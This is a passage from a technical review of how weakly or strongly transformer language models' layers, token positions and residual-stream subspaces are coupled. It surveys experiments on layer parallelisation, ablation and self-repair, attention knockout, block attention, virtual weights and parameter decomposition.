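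*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) points out that this plot comes from a model with seven cycles of seven fast updates, while the experiments used two cycles of two. Even in the longer run, the fast module's updates remained well above zero. Settling also matters for training, because HRM saves memory by calculating weight changes as if both modules had reached a fixed point. After the first slow update, the version used in the experiments makes only one more fast update before relying on this assumption. Neither paper shows that the fast module settled in the version that produced the scores.

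Jolicoeur-Martineau also built a smaller model that does not assume equilibrium and backpropagates through all the updates in a cycle. It solved 87.4 percent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 56.5 percent when it used HRM's shortcut. It uses one network for both roles, and a version with two networks solved 82.4 percent. The model still updates one state six times for each update of the other.

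In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied HRM's combined state after each full round of cycles. Once HRM had found a correct answer to a very hard puzzle, it kept that answer, but on very easy puzzles, with only a row or even a single cell missing, it remained stable only about 75 percent of the time. Adding easier puzzles to the training data removed this instability. Ren and Liu also found fixed points that corresponded to wrong answers, where the state could get stuck. These results concern the combined state, so we can't tell from them whether the fast module settles within a cycle.

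The division into fast and slow modules explains little of HRM's success on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles with coloured grids. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score, and the remaining gap may be partly because HRM uses more computation. An outer loop that feeds the model's result back in for refinement had a much larger effect. Compared with a single pass, two passes raised the score by 13 points and eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using the loop during training.

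HRM's slow state is also unlikely to be an aggregate of its fast state, because an aggregate should vary along fewer dimensions than the block it stands for. Wang and colleagues estimated roughly how many dimensions each state varies along by calculating its participation ratio. Both ratios were close to 41 before training on Sudoku, but afterward the ratio was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives a simpler interpretation, in which the slow state is the current proposed answer and the fast state is working material for improving it.

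The relation may be different for language. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) trained models with slow and fast modules on web text and found that the slow state moved closer to the fast module's refined state with each cycle. The paper interprets this as gradual aggregation, but a slow state that just copied the fast one would follow the same trend. The finding therefore does not show that a smaller set of variables could replace the fast module.

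## Measured coupling between layers and between token positions

If two adjacent layers are weakly coupled, the second should add almost the same thing to the residual stream whether or not the first has run. Let f_1(x) and f_2(x) be what the two layers add when they read a state x. In the normal order, x becomes

x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))

and the coupling is the part of the second layer's output that depends on the first:

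c = f_2(x + f_1(x)) − f_2(x)

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) calls this the cross-interaction term. If it is small, the two layers could run in parallel, both reading x, with little effect on the result. Swapping them should also have little effect if the coupling is also small in the reverse order. Removing the first layer should barely change what the second one adds, although the output loses f_1(x).

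Running the layers in parallel is the cleanest test because it removes c and nothing else. Swapping them can miss strong coupling. Suppose two layers each double the state x by adding a copy of it. Applying them in either order gives 4x, but running them in parallel gives 3x, so the coupling is as large as the original state. This is a counterexample to Garcia's argument that layers which swap harmlessly must have a small cross-interaction term. Removing a layer can overstate coupling, because it can do a lot of damage even when c is zero.

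### Running and reordering layers

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, ran adjacent layers in parallel in Llama 2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models and equals 6 for a model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one sixth. Running layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1.

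This change cut 13 links and increased the average loss per token by about 0.38 (the logarithm of 9.1/6.2), or 0.03 per link if all the links mattered equally. Each link is therefore fairly weak on average, but the errors add up, as in the earlier bound for blocks. Making all the layers from 17 to 27 read the same state raised perplexity to 9.3, a similar increase from a much shorter stretch of layers, probably because it also cut the links between layers further apart. Removing a layer did more harm than running a pair in parallel, so the first layer's output evidently matters more to the model as a whole than to the second layer.

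The next table gives accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short description. Random guessing scores 25 percent on either.

| Layers of Llama 2 7B run in parallel pairs | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 78.2 |
| 18 to 28 | 46.3 | 77.8 |
| 14 to 28 | 45.3 | 76.7 |
| 12 to 28 | 40.8 | 75.8 |
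| 10 to 28 | 35.2 | 73.7 |

Cutting the links from layer 14 onwards hardly affects the MMLU score, but including layers 12 and 13 lowers it by another 4.5 points. The HellaSwag score falls much more gradually. Whether the coupling between two layers counts as weak therefore depends on the task as well as the layers. These scores may also overstate how well the method works, because the fast version that produced them adds up the attention outputs of both layers before running their MLPs, so the layers still exchange some information.

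Fine-tuning can recover some of the accuracy lost to the cut. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, running layers 13 to 25 in pairs reduced MMLU accuracy to 83.6 percent of its original value, and further training of those layers brought it back to 94.4 percent. The recovery shows that the layers can learn to work without the links, but not that the links were weak in the original model.

Earlier studies had found that middle layers tolerate rearrangement. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, skipped layers, reordered them and ran them in parallel without retraining. Performance on some kinds of problem held up well, and the middle layers were surprisingly uniform, unlike the lowest and last ones. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbours in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They report that the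 models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, though interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

Garcia measured the effect of swapping layers by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping any two adjacent layers changed the next-token distribution by less than 0.10. In Qwen3-8B, the least harmful swap changed it by 0.056, while copying one of the same two layers over the other changed it by 0.334. The two layers therefore compute different things, even though their order matters little. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the swap's small effect, that the layers are near copies of each other.

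Layers that swap easily can still be harmful to remove. Of the sets of three layers that Garcia removed from each model, the least harmful raised perplexity by 28.3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but only 10.2 percent in Qwen3-8B, even though Llama's layers swapped more easily. The comparison is rough because the swap tests used different prompts for the two models. It still suggests that weak coupling and redundancy are separate properties, since a layer can be nearly independent of its neighbours while the output still depends on it.

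### How later layers respond to a missing one

A change in the output doesn't show which later layers responded to the intervention. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the response directly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten maths word problems and compared each later layer's contribution with its contribution in the normal run. If d is a later layer's normal contribution and d′ its contribution after the skip, they computed the relative change

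‖d − d′‖ / ‖d‖

and took the largest value over all tokens and problems. Using the maximum brings this closer than most measurements to the worst-case constants of the error bounds, although ten problems are a small sample.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed the contributions of later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but damaged the output about as much as skipping an earlier one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the layers in the second half perform important computations largely independently of one another.

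They also looked for direct links by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. They found a few strongly linked pairs. Some were far apart in the network, so tests on adjacent layers would miss them.

The response may also be weak because layers in the second half add less relative to the size of the stream. Skipping a small update would disturb later layers only slightly, even if they were very sensitive. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) separated the size of the missing update from the response to it in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*. They bypassed each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and counted how often the model's top prediction changed. On general text, it changed an average of 13 percent of the time for OLMo-2 7B and 27 percent for the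 smaller OLMo-2 1B.

In six training runs of Pythia-160M, this share rose from 29 percent at an early checkpoint to 37 percent at the end, while the missing updates grew from 39 to 59 percent of the size of the stream. Tao and colleagues then rescaled the updates so that both checkpoints lost the same relative amount. The final model's output changed slightly less than the early model's, averaged over four scales. Each layer mattered more after training because the layers' updates had grown relative to the stream, even though the rest of the network had become slightly less sensitive on average.

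That average does not show how the result depends on the size of the disturbance. At a quarter of the matched size, the final model was more sensitive than the early one, but at full size it was less sensitive. In Simon and Ando's linear systems, one coefficient describes the coupling for disturbances of every size because the response is proportional to the disturbance, but no single coefficient would describe the coupling in these models.

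### Compensation after removal

A small change in the output can also hide strong coupling. Suppose one layer adds 1 to the score of the correct token, and a later layer subtracts 0.7 times whatever the first one added. Removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The first layer therefore looks unimportant, even though the second layer's output depends strongly on it.

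McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found behaviour like this in a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt and recorded how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's top answer. Often a later attention layer contributed more, and some later MLPs that normally lowered the score lowered it less. At middle depths, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the lost score.

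McGrath and colleagues nevertheless describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled", because replacing one layer's output affected only a few later layers. This coupling is sparse but not weak. Courtois's error analysis depends on the maximum coupling between blocks, so a few strong links would be enough to make the approximation inaccurate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

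Perhaps 30 percent of it came from normalisation. Before a model computes its output scores, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division makes everything that remains larger. This step gives every component some influence on the effects of all the others, even if no later layer uses its output.

It is less clear whether later layers respond specially to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they don't, and that the apparent repair is ordinary coupling that was there all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (0) to fully reversed (−1), and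 measured how much other directions further along contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A straight line means that the component's contribution varies with the signal all the time. If the component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay constant until the signal had fallen far enough, and then increase. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal in the normal model, so removing the signal also removes the opposition.

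Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other directions. Their strongest evidence that the coupling is a fixed property is the correlation (0.73) between its size and how closely the two components' weights align.

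Compensation could also be a general tolerance of disturbances, unrelated to what the missing part computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in an image model by comparing the removal of a block's output with unrelated disturbances of the same size. The compensation depended on what the block computed. Tao and colleagues used similar controls in Pythia and OLMo-2 and found no compensation specific to the missing update. The effect may therefore be particular to some models or tasks.

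Redundancy can also make removal look harmless. In GPT-2 Medium, a pruning method that scored layers one at a time rated layers 2 and 3 the least important, but Garcia found that removing both raised perplexity by 63 percent. If either layer can compensate for the loss of the other, removing one has little effect, and that small effect is weak evidence of how strongly other parts of the network depend on it.

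### Why layers are awkward blocks

A layer runs once, and no later layer can influence it. It therefore has no repeated internal interactions that would let it settle, whereas two offices exchange heat until their temperatures match. It also has no lasting state of its own, because its output merges with the residual stream. An aggregate variable could summarise only the layer's single contribution.

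Grouping layers into longer stretches doesn't solve this. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes sharp boundaries at layers 6 and 25 of a 36-layer model. Skipping or repeating a stretch that crosses layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Skipping layers after layer 25 was roughly harmless, and repeating layers 18 to 22 helped slightly. But these boundaries separate layers whose states give different predictions. Layers within a group resemble one another, like the merged neurons in the verification theorems, and needn't interact strongly.

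The experiments on layers are more useful as evidence about how errors travel. They indicate that when an error enters in the second half of a network, the later layers respond to it only weakly, so the worst-case bounds are probably far too pessimistic there.

### Cutting the links between token positions

Token positions persist from the first layer to the last, so many layers update each position's state. Only attention can move information between positions, so the coupling between them can be switched off exactly. *Map the Flow* (2025), a study of language models that process video, applies the usual method, attention knockout. It sets the attention score from one token to another to minus infinity, so that softmax gives the link a weight of zero, and then reports the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, counts as −75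 percent.

Knocking out one attention link also strengthens the others, because the weights must still add up to 1. If a token's attention weights on three others are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and we block the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Some of the measured effect may come from this extra attention rather than from the missing information.

The causal mask in most language models rules out mutual influence between positions, but the error bound for decoupled blocks doesn't require it.

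### Encoding passages separately

Cutting the links between passages can save computation. Many systems answer a question by retrieving documents and placing them before it in the prompt. In a standard model, each document's internal state depends on whatever precedes it, so the system has to recompute that state whenever the selection changes. If each document were encoded alone, the system could store the result and reuse it.

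*Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024) divides a prompt into pieces that are independent in meaning. Each retrieved passage is one piece, and the user's question is the last. The same principle could make a piece of each function in a program, each turn in a conversation or each worked example. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) sets out the procedure:

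1. The model encodes every piece except the last, with attention restricted to tokens in the same piece.
2. It assigns each token a position according to its place in the whole prompt.
3. It joins the stored keys and values (the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens) and uses them to process the last piece, which can attend to everything.

Encoding the passages separately comes close to an experimental test of the claim that blocks are independent in the short run. The passages can't influence one another while the model encodes them, and the question then draws on all of them. In the terms that Shpak and colleagues use, this tests whether the prompt is decomposable. It doesn't test whether the prompt is aggregable, meaning that one variable could stand for each passage, because the question's tokens can still attend to every token of every passage at every layer.

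Models trained with full attention do lose accuracy. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024) reports noticeably worse performance without fine-tuning, and the loss grows with the number of separate pieces. *APE* (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-chat on retrieved documents and on worked examples and also found losses, which were especially large on reasoning tasks such as the maths word problems of GSM8K.

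Retrieved passages usually come from unrelated documents, so little in their meaning requires them to interact. The losses show that pieces of text with independent content can still be coupled inside the network, so meaning is an unreliable guide to where to place the boundaries between blocks.

Part of the loss may come from tokens spreading their attention too evenly, rather than from one passage lacking information from another. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* links poor performance to unusually high attention entropy, a measure of this evenness. Four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have about 0.24. Two methods of reducing the entropy narrowed the accuracy gap without restoring the links between passages, though neither worked consistently enough to close it. This suggests that the last piece has trouble using states it wasn't trained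 to use. If so, the raw loss overstates how much the passages depend on one another.

Fine-tuning is another way to repair the damage. Block fine-tuning trains the model with both separate and full attention. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* reports that the method's developers claim it improves performance on separately encoded text and preserves the ability to use full attention. As with layers run in parallel, a successful repair would show that the task can be done with weak coupling, but the original model may still have relied on strong coupling.

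### Where information crosses between positions

Knockouts can locate the crossing more precisely. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a phrase that makes a model change language. It blocks access to the trigger tokens by zeroing their stored keys and values, and finds two critical layers, 0 and 17. The coupling between these positions is therefore concentrated at particular depths, unlike the constant leak of heat between rooms.

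Facts about a named subject reach the last token in later layers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) compares GPT-2 with two Mamba models, which carry information between tokens by a different mechanism. In all of them, blocking the last token's access to the subject in late-intermediate layers clearly reduced the probability of the right answer. Geva and colleagues reported the same pattern for transformers in 2023.

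Csordás and colleagues used a broader intervention in Llama 3.1 8B. At a chosen layer, they replaced the whole vector at one token position with an average vector that held no specific information, and measured how much the predicted answer changed. On an arithmetic question, erasing any token affected the answer until about the middle of the network. After that, erasing earlier tokens had minimal effect. The results were less clear for a question that required two steps of factual reasoning, but the second half of the network again contributed little.

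They found the same division in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping a layer only at earlier positions and measuring the effect only at later ones. Layers in the second half hardly affected later positions, apart from a few at the very top. Yet those layers were important for predicting the next token at their own position. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated both kinds of test on Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. Dependence on earlier tokens again fell sharply in the second half, at about the same relative depth in every model size. Versions trained for long reasoning behaved the same way.

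Positions therefore seem to be strongly coupled in the first half of the network and weakly coupled in the second. In Simon and Ando's account, blocks start out nearly independent and their influence on one another builds up over time, whereas in these models positions exchange information first and become more independent later. The clustering theory also predicts strong interaction early in the pass, but it attributes the later weak interaction to tokens gathering together, which none of these experiments measured.

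### Layers and positions on the same criterion

The fairest way to compare coupling between layers with coupling between positions is to cut only the influence between blocks and measure the change in output. This can be done by masking attention between positions and by running layers in parallel, since deleting a layer also removes its own contribution. In Llama 2 7B, cutting the links within pairs of layers from 14 to 28 lowered the MMLU score by half a percentage point, while starting at layer 12 lowered it by 5 points and starting at layer 10 by nearly 11. Masking attention between passages caused noticeable losses in models without fine-tuning, and blocking one important token could remove much of the support for the right answer.

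These results don't show which kind of block is more weakly coupled, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures. None of them compared the two directly by making both cuts in one model on the same text and reporting the same quantity for each, such as the KL divergence of the next-token distribution.

Averages would also mislead in such a comparison. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of positions, and nearly all could be irrelevant to an answer that depends on one link between the subject and the last token. The average coupling would then be tiny, and a bound based on the maximum would be useless. The same problem exists between layers on a smaller scale, since Csordás and colleagues found a few strong links among many weak ones.

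On present evidence, token positions in the second half of a network are the best candidates for weakly coupled groups of variables. They persist from layer to layer, and replacing an earlier position's entire state in those layers has little effect on the answer. But each position's state is still a vector with thousands of components, and later layers at the same position continue to change it. Weak coupling between positions is no reason to expect that one variable could replace that vector.

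## Measured coupling between subspaces of the residual stream

Different parts of a network use different directions in the state at a token position. If the rest of the computation barely affects some group of these directions, the subspace they span could serve as a block.

Subspaces have two advantages over layers and neurons as candidate blocks. They persist from layer to layer, and they do not have to align with individual neurons.

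### Virtual weights

An attention head or neuron reads from the stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another. An MLP neuron in GPT-2, for example, reads along a direction r, applies a nonlinear function g, and writes the result along a direction w. If the stream is x, the neuron adds

g(r·x) w

Components only add to the stream, so a later neuron with reading direction r′ receives a separate contribution from each earlier neuron. This contribution is the earlier neuron's activation times r′·w, where w is the earlier neuron's writing direction. The number r′·w is the virtual weight between the two neurons. For larger components, the virtual weight is a matrix, the later component's input matrix times the earlier one's output matrix. The model doesn't store virtual weights, but they act like direct connections, even between components many layers apart.

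A virtual weight of zero between two neurons rules out only direct influence. The earlier neuron can still affect the later one through a third component or through normalisation.

### How a change of basis creates or hides blocks

Whether a system has weakly coupled blocks can depend on the coordinates we use to describe it. Suppose a linear layer updates a state with two coordinates, x and y, as follows:

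x′ = 0.7x + 0.2y

y′ = 0.2x + 0.7y

Each coordinate clearly influences the other. But if we describe the state by the sum s = x + y and the difference d = x − y, the same layer becomes

s′ = 0.9s

d′ = 0.5d

The matrix is now diagonal, so s and d don't influence each other. If the layer ran repeatedly, d would be a fast variable and s a slow one. A researcher who looked only at x and y would miss both facts.

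A forward pass is harder to decouple because its layers differ. If the next layer doubles x and leaves y unchanged, x and y are independent there, but the new sum is 1.5s + 0.5d, so it depends on the old difference as well as the old sum. The sum and difference, which decoupled the previous layer, are therefore coupled in this one. A subspace can serve as a block through several layers only if one choice of coordinates works reasonably well for all of them.

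Nonlinear functions cause a similar problem, even for orthogonal directions such as s and d. When x = 1 and y = −1, the sum is 0 and the difference is 2. ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the sum becomes 1. If the difference had also been 0, the sum would have stayed at 0, so the difference affects the sum after ReLU.

Superposition is a further obstacle. A network can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are only roughly orthogonal. A stream with d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so some features in any larger set must interfere. For example, three features in a plane can point 120 degrees apart, but reading any one of them also picks up −0.5 times each of the others.

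### Overlap between the subspaces that components use

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured the overlap between what each component writes and what each later component reads, in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If W is the writer's output matrix and R the reader's input matrix, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons, it is the absolute cosine of the angle between the writing and reading directions. If the two components' directions are randomly oriented, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, this corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

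An earlier head can affect a later head's queries (what it looks for), keys (which positions match) or values (what it copies). Averaged over these three channels, between 70 and 89 percent of head pairs in each model had an overlap more than two standard deviations from chance, and many of these overlapped less than chance. In GPT-2 small's value channel, 65 percent of pairs overlapped less than chance and 25 percent more.

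Training produces this separation. At the start, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs were that far from chance in either direction. In two Pythia models, strong overlaps appeared within the first thousand steps, while unusually weak ones developed later and became more common until the end of training. This is some evidence that ordinary training keeps certain components apart, although the overlaps it reduces were already small.

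However, C doesn't measure how strongly one component influences another. It ignores the overall size of the weights and how often the components are active. If a writer and a reader both use every direction equally, the reader receives everything the writer sends, but C is exactly at chance. As Wang points out, the map shows potential connections, not what passes between components on a given input.

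Wang also grouped GPT-2 small's heads by their strongest overlaps into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads, which let the model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Freezing the outputs of the whole community removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence, while freezing the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 percent. Copying therefore depends on the community, but the test doesn't show that the community works independently of the other four.

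Wang pooled the overlaps of all the heads to find the directions they use most, then picked the two most closely tied to token position. Deleting these two dimensions throughout the network removed 82 to 96 percent of the copying ability in six models, whereas deleting two random dimensions removed at most 3 percent. But the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the worst-affected models could hardly predict text. Much of the network evidently uses these two dimensions as a shared channel, so they are a poor candidate for a separate block.

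Almost all overlaps between neurons in GPT-2 small were close to chance, but large overlaps were far more common than chance would predict. If the directions were random, 14 of the about 620 million pairs would have a cosine of 0.2 or more, but Wang found 140,927. As with layers and token positions, the strongest links can't be seen in the average.

Earlier, *Talking Heads* (2024) examined one case of each of the three kinds of influence between heads. The heads communicated through subspaces of only one or two dimensions in the query and value cases, but the paper found no such subspace in the key case. One or two numbers could then describe everything that passes between the heads in the first two cases, which is the kind of summary an aggregate variable should provide.

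Information can also move from one subspace to another. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compared 11-dimensional subspaces of the 128-dimensional residual stream in small transformers, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). The subspace that attention wrote to closely matched the one the MLP read from (0.92), and the one the MLP wrote to closely matched the one the output stage read from (0.89). But the subspaces the MLP read from and wrote to scored only 0.33, and random subspaces of that size would score a little under 0.3. A variable in such a network would occupy one subspace before the MLP and a largely different one after it, so a single fixed subspace would not capture it at both points.

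### Splitting the stream into independent subspaces

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for natural subspaces without first proposing a causal model of the task. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, relies on many features being mutually exclusive. For example, each position has only one previous token, so the features for different previous tokens are never active together and can share a small subspace with little interference. Features that often occur together, such as those for a previous token and a topic, would interfere if they shared directions.

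For example, suppose a horizontal plane contains three features, only one of which is active at a time, and the vertical axis contains two more. Seen from above, every state lies on one of three lines, so most states have a close neighbour. If we instead project the states onto a vertical plane, we mix features from the two groups, and the states spread out over the plane. Short distances between neighbours are therefore a sign of a good split. The method works in three steps:

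1. It rotates the stream's coordinates and divides them into small groups of equal size.
2. It adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance from each state to its nearest neighbour within each group.
3. It merges two groups if their mutual information, relative to their size, stays above a threshold, and then continues adjusting the rotation.

Huang and Hahn first tested the idea on a toy network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one active per group. After training, each group had its own subspace, and features overlapped only within their own group. The method recovered both subspaces almost perfectly. Superposition is therefore compatible with separate blocks if the interference stays within each block. But when each group was inactive 75 percent of the time, the two subspaces were no longer fully orthogonal, because features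 from different groups rarely occurred together and their overlap caused little interference.

In GPT-2 small, the method divided the 768 dimensions into 11 to 13 subspaces, depending on the layer. At one layer, different subspaces held the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. Huang and Hahn ran interchange interventions on one subspace at a time, in five tests based on circuits that other researchers had identified. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points. Replacing the next most important subspace lowered it by 5 points, and replacing any one of the remaining eleven lowered it by less than 2.

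A Gini coefficient summarises each test. It is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has all the effect. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative method. This gap probably overstates the advantage somewhat, because the 0.71 comes from the best of 24 settings, chosen using the same five tests. The averages for the 24 settings ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

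The method also found separate subspaces in larger models. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that contradicted what it had learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Replacing one 256-dimensional subspace disrupted the model's use of its own knowledge without affecting its use of the prompt, and replacing a 64-dimensional subspace had the opposite effect.

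These are the most promising candidates for blocks inside a token position, but the method selects for statistical independence rather than weak coupling. The two digits in a random addition problem are statistically independent, yet the network has to combine them to find the sum. Conversely, two subspaces can be correlated because both depend on the same earlier word, even if neither influences the other. Huang and Hahn also found a separate split for each layer they tested, so their results don't show that a subspace at one layer continues as the same block at the next.

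### Interference weights

Even with a perfect list of features, we would still have to decide which connections between them matter. When many features share a small residual stream, some pairs have large virtual weights only because their directions overlap. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

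They trained a transformer with one layer, a stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact. They approximated the MLP with 4,096 more interpretable features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They then measured two properties:

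- Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed.
- Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when the weight is removed. If the loss falls, the weight is harmful.

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths through the model strongly favour different tokens. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

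In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, about 40 percent were harmful, and 12.7 percent had no effect. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The helpful weights had much larger effects than the harmful ones, and their total benefit was about 13 times the total harm.

The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its importance. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. Removing the same share of weights by size raised the loss far more. Large weights can also cancel each other. For one feature that responds to line breaks, the largest direct weights came from token positions, but attention supplied an almost equal and opposite input, so position had little effect overall.

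The 15 percent of virtual weights that remained still numbered about 50 million, far more than the model's original parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of features is responsible and that the same model could be much sparser in another basis. If so, their counts depend on the basis as much as on the model, just as the coupling in the two-coordinate example depended on whether we used x and y or their sum and difference.

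### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its states. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the network's parameters as a sum of components, each of which can span several layers. They train the components to add up to the original parameters, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the components with the largest effects and trains their sum to reproduce the original output.

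The tests used only toy networks. In one that stored five features in two dimensions, the method found one component per feature, each pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 10 percent too small. In another, which computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, it found a component for each function, but some components also contained part of another function. Removing such a component damaged the output whenever the other function was in use.

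Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, tried a related method on a similar network with five features in two dimensions. They looked for a small set of parameter directions that could reconstruct how the difference between two outputs responds to small changes in the weights. The directions they found were again nearly perfect, but the reconstruction error was 19 percent, which they attribute to interference when several features are active at once. Ignoring interactions between the directions can therefore leave a substantial error even when the directions themselves are right, at least when so many features share so few dimensions.

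Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents that each read one direction and write one direction. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token position. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant subcomponents are partly or fully removed in any combination. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

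On average, 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents that were ever active, or about 2 percent, were important at any one token position. The next table shows the effect of leaving out the others.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss (nats per token) | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
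| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss increases from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after only 12 percent of its training. The omitted subcomponents therefore contribute much of what the model learned in the rest of its training, even though each seems unimportant where the method leaves it out.

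Each subcomponent is a piece of a rule for updating the state, so it is not a block in Simon and Ando's sense, which is a group of variables. But the experiment tests whether most of the network can be ignored on a given input, which is an assumption behind any small causal model.

### Many small couplings

Partly removing unimportant subcomponents at random raised the loss by 0.13 nats. The harmful combinations found by an optimiser had a much larger effect. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to search, 3.8 with 80 steps and 40 with 320 steps. At 320 steps, the output had almost nothing in common with the original.

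The same thing happened for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895, but also keeping some of the others, in amounts chosen to do harm, reduced it to less than 0.0005, which suggests that the six are not the whole mechanism. When Braun and colleagues required the explanation to withstand such choices, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the worst choice they found left the probability at 0.443.

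Small overlaps could add up to such a difference. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional stream have a typical overlap of 0.036, so one active feature barely disturbs another. If 100 other features are equally active and their effects have unrelated signs, the total disturbance is typically about 0.36. If all the effects have the same sign, it is 3.6, more than three times the signal. An optimiser searches for this larger total, whereas a random test measures something like the smaller one.

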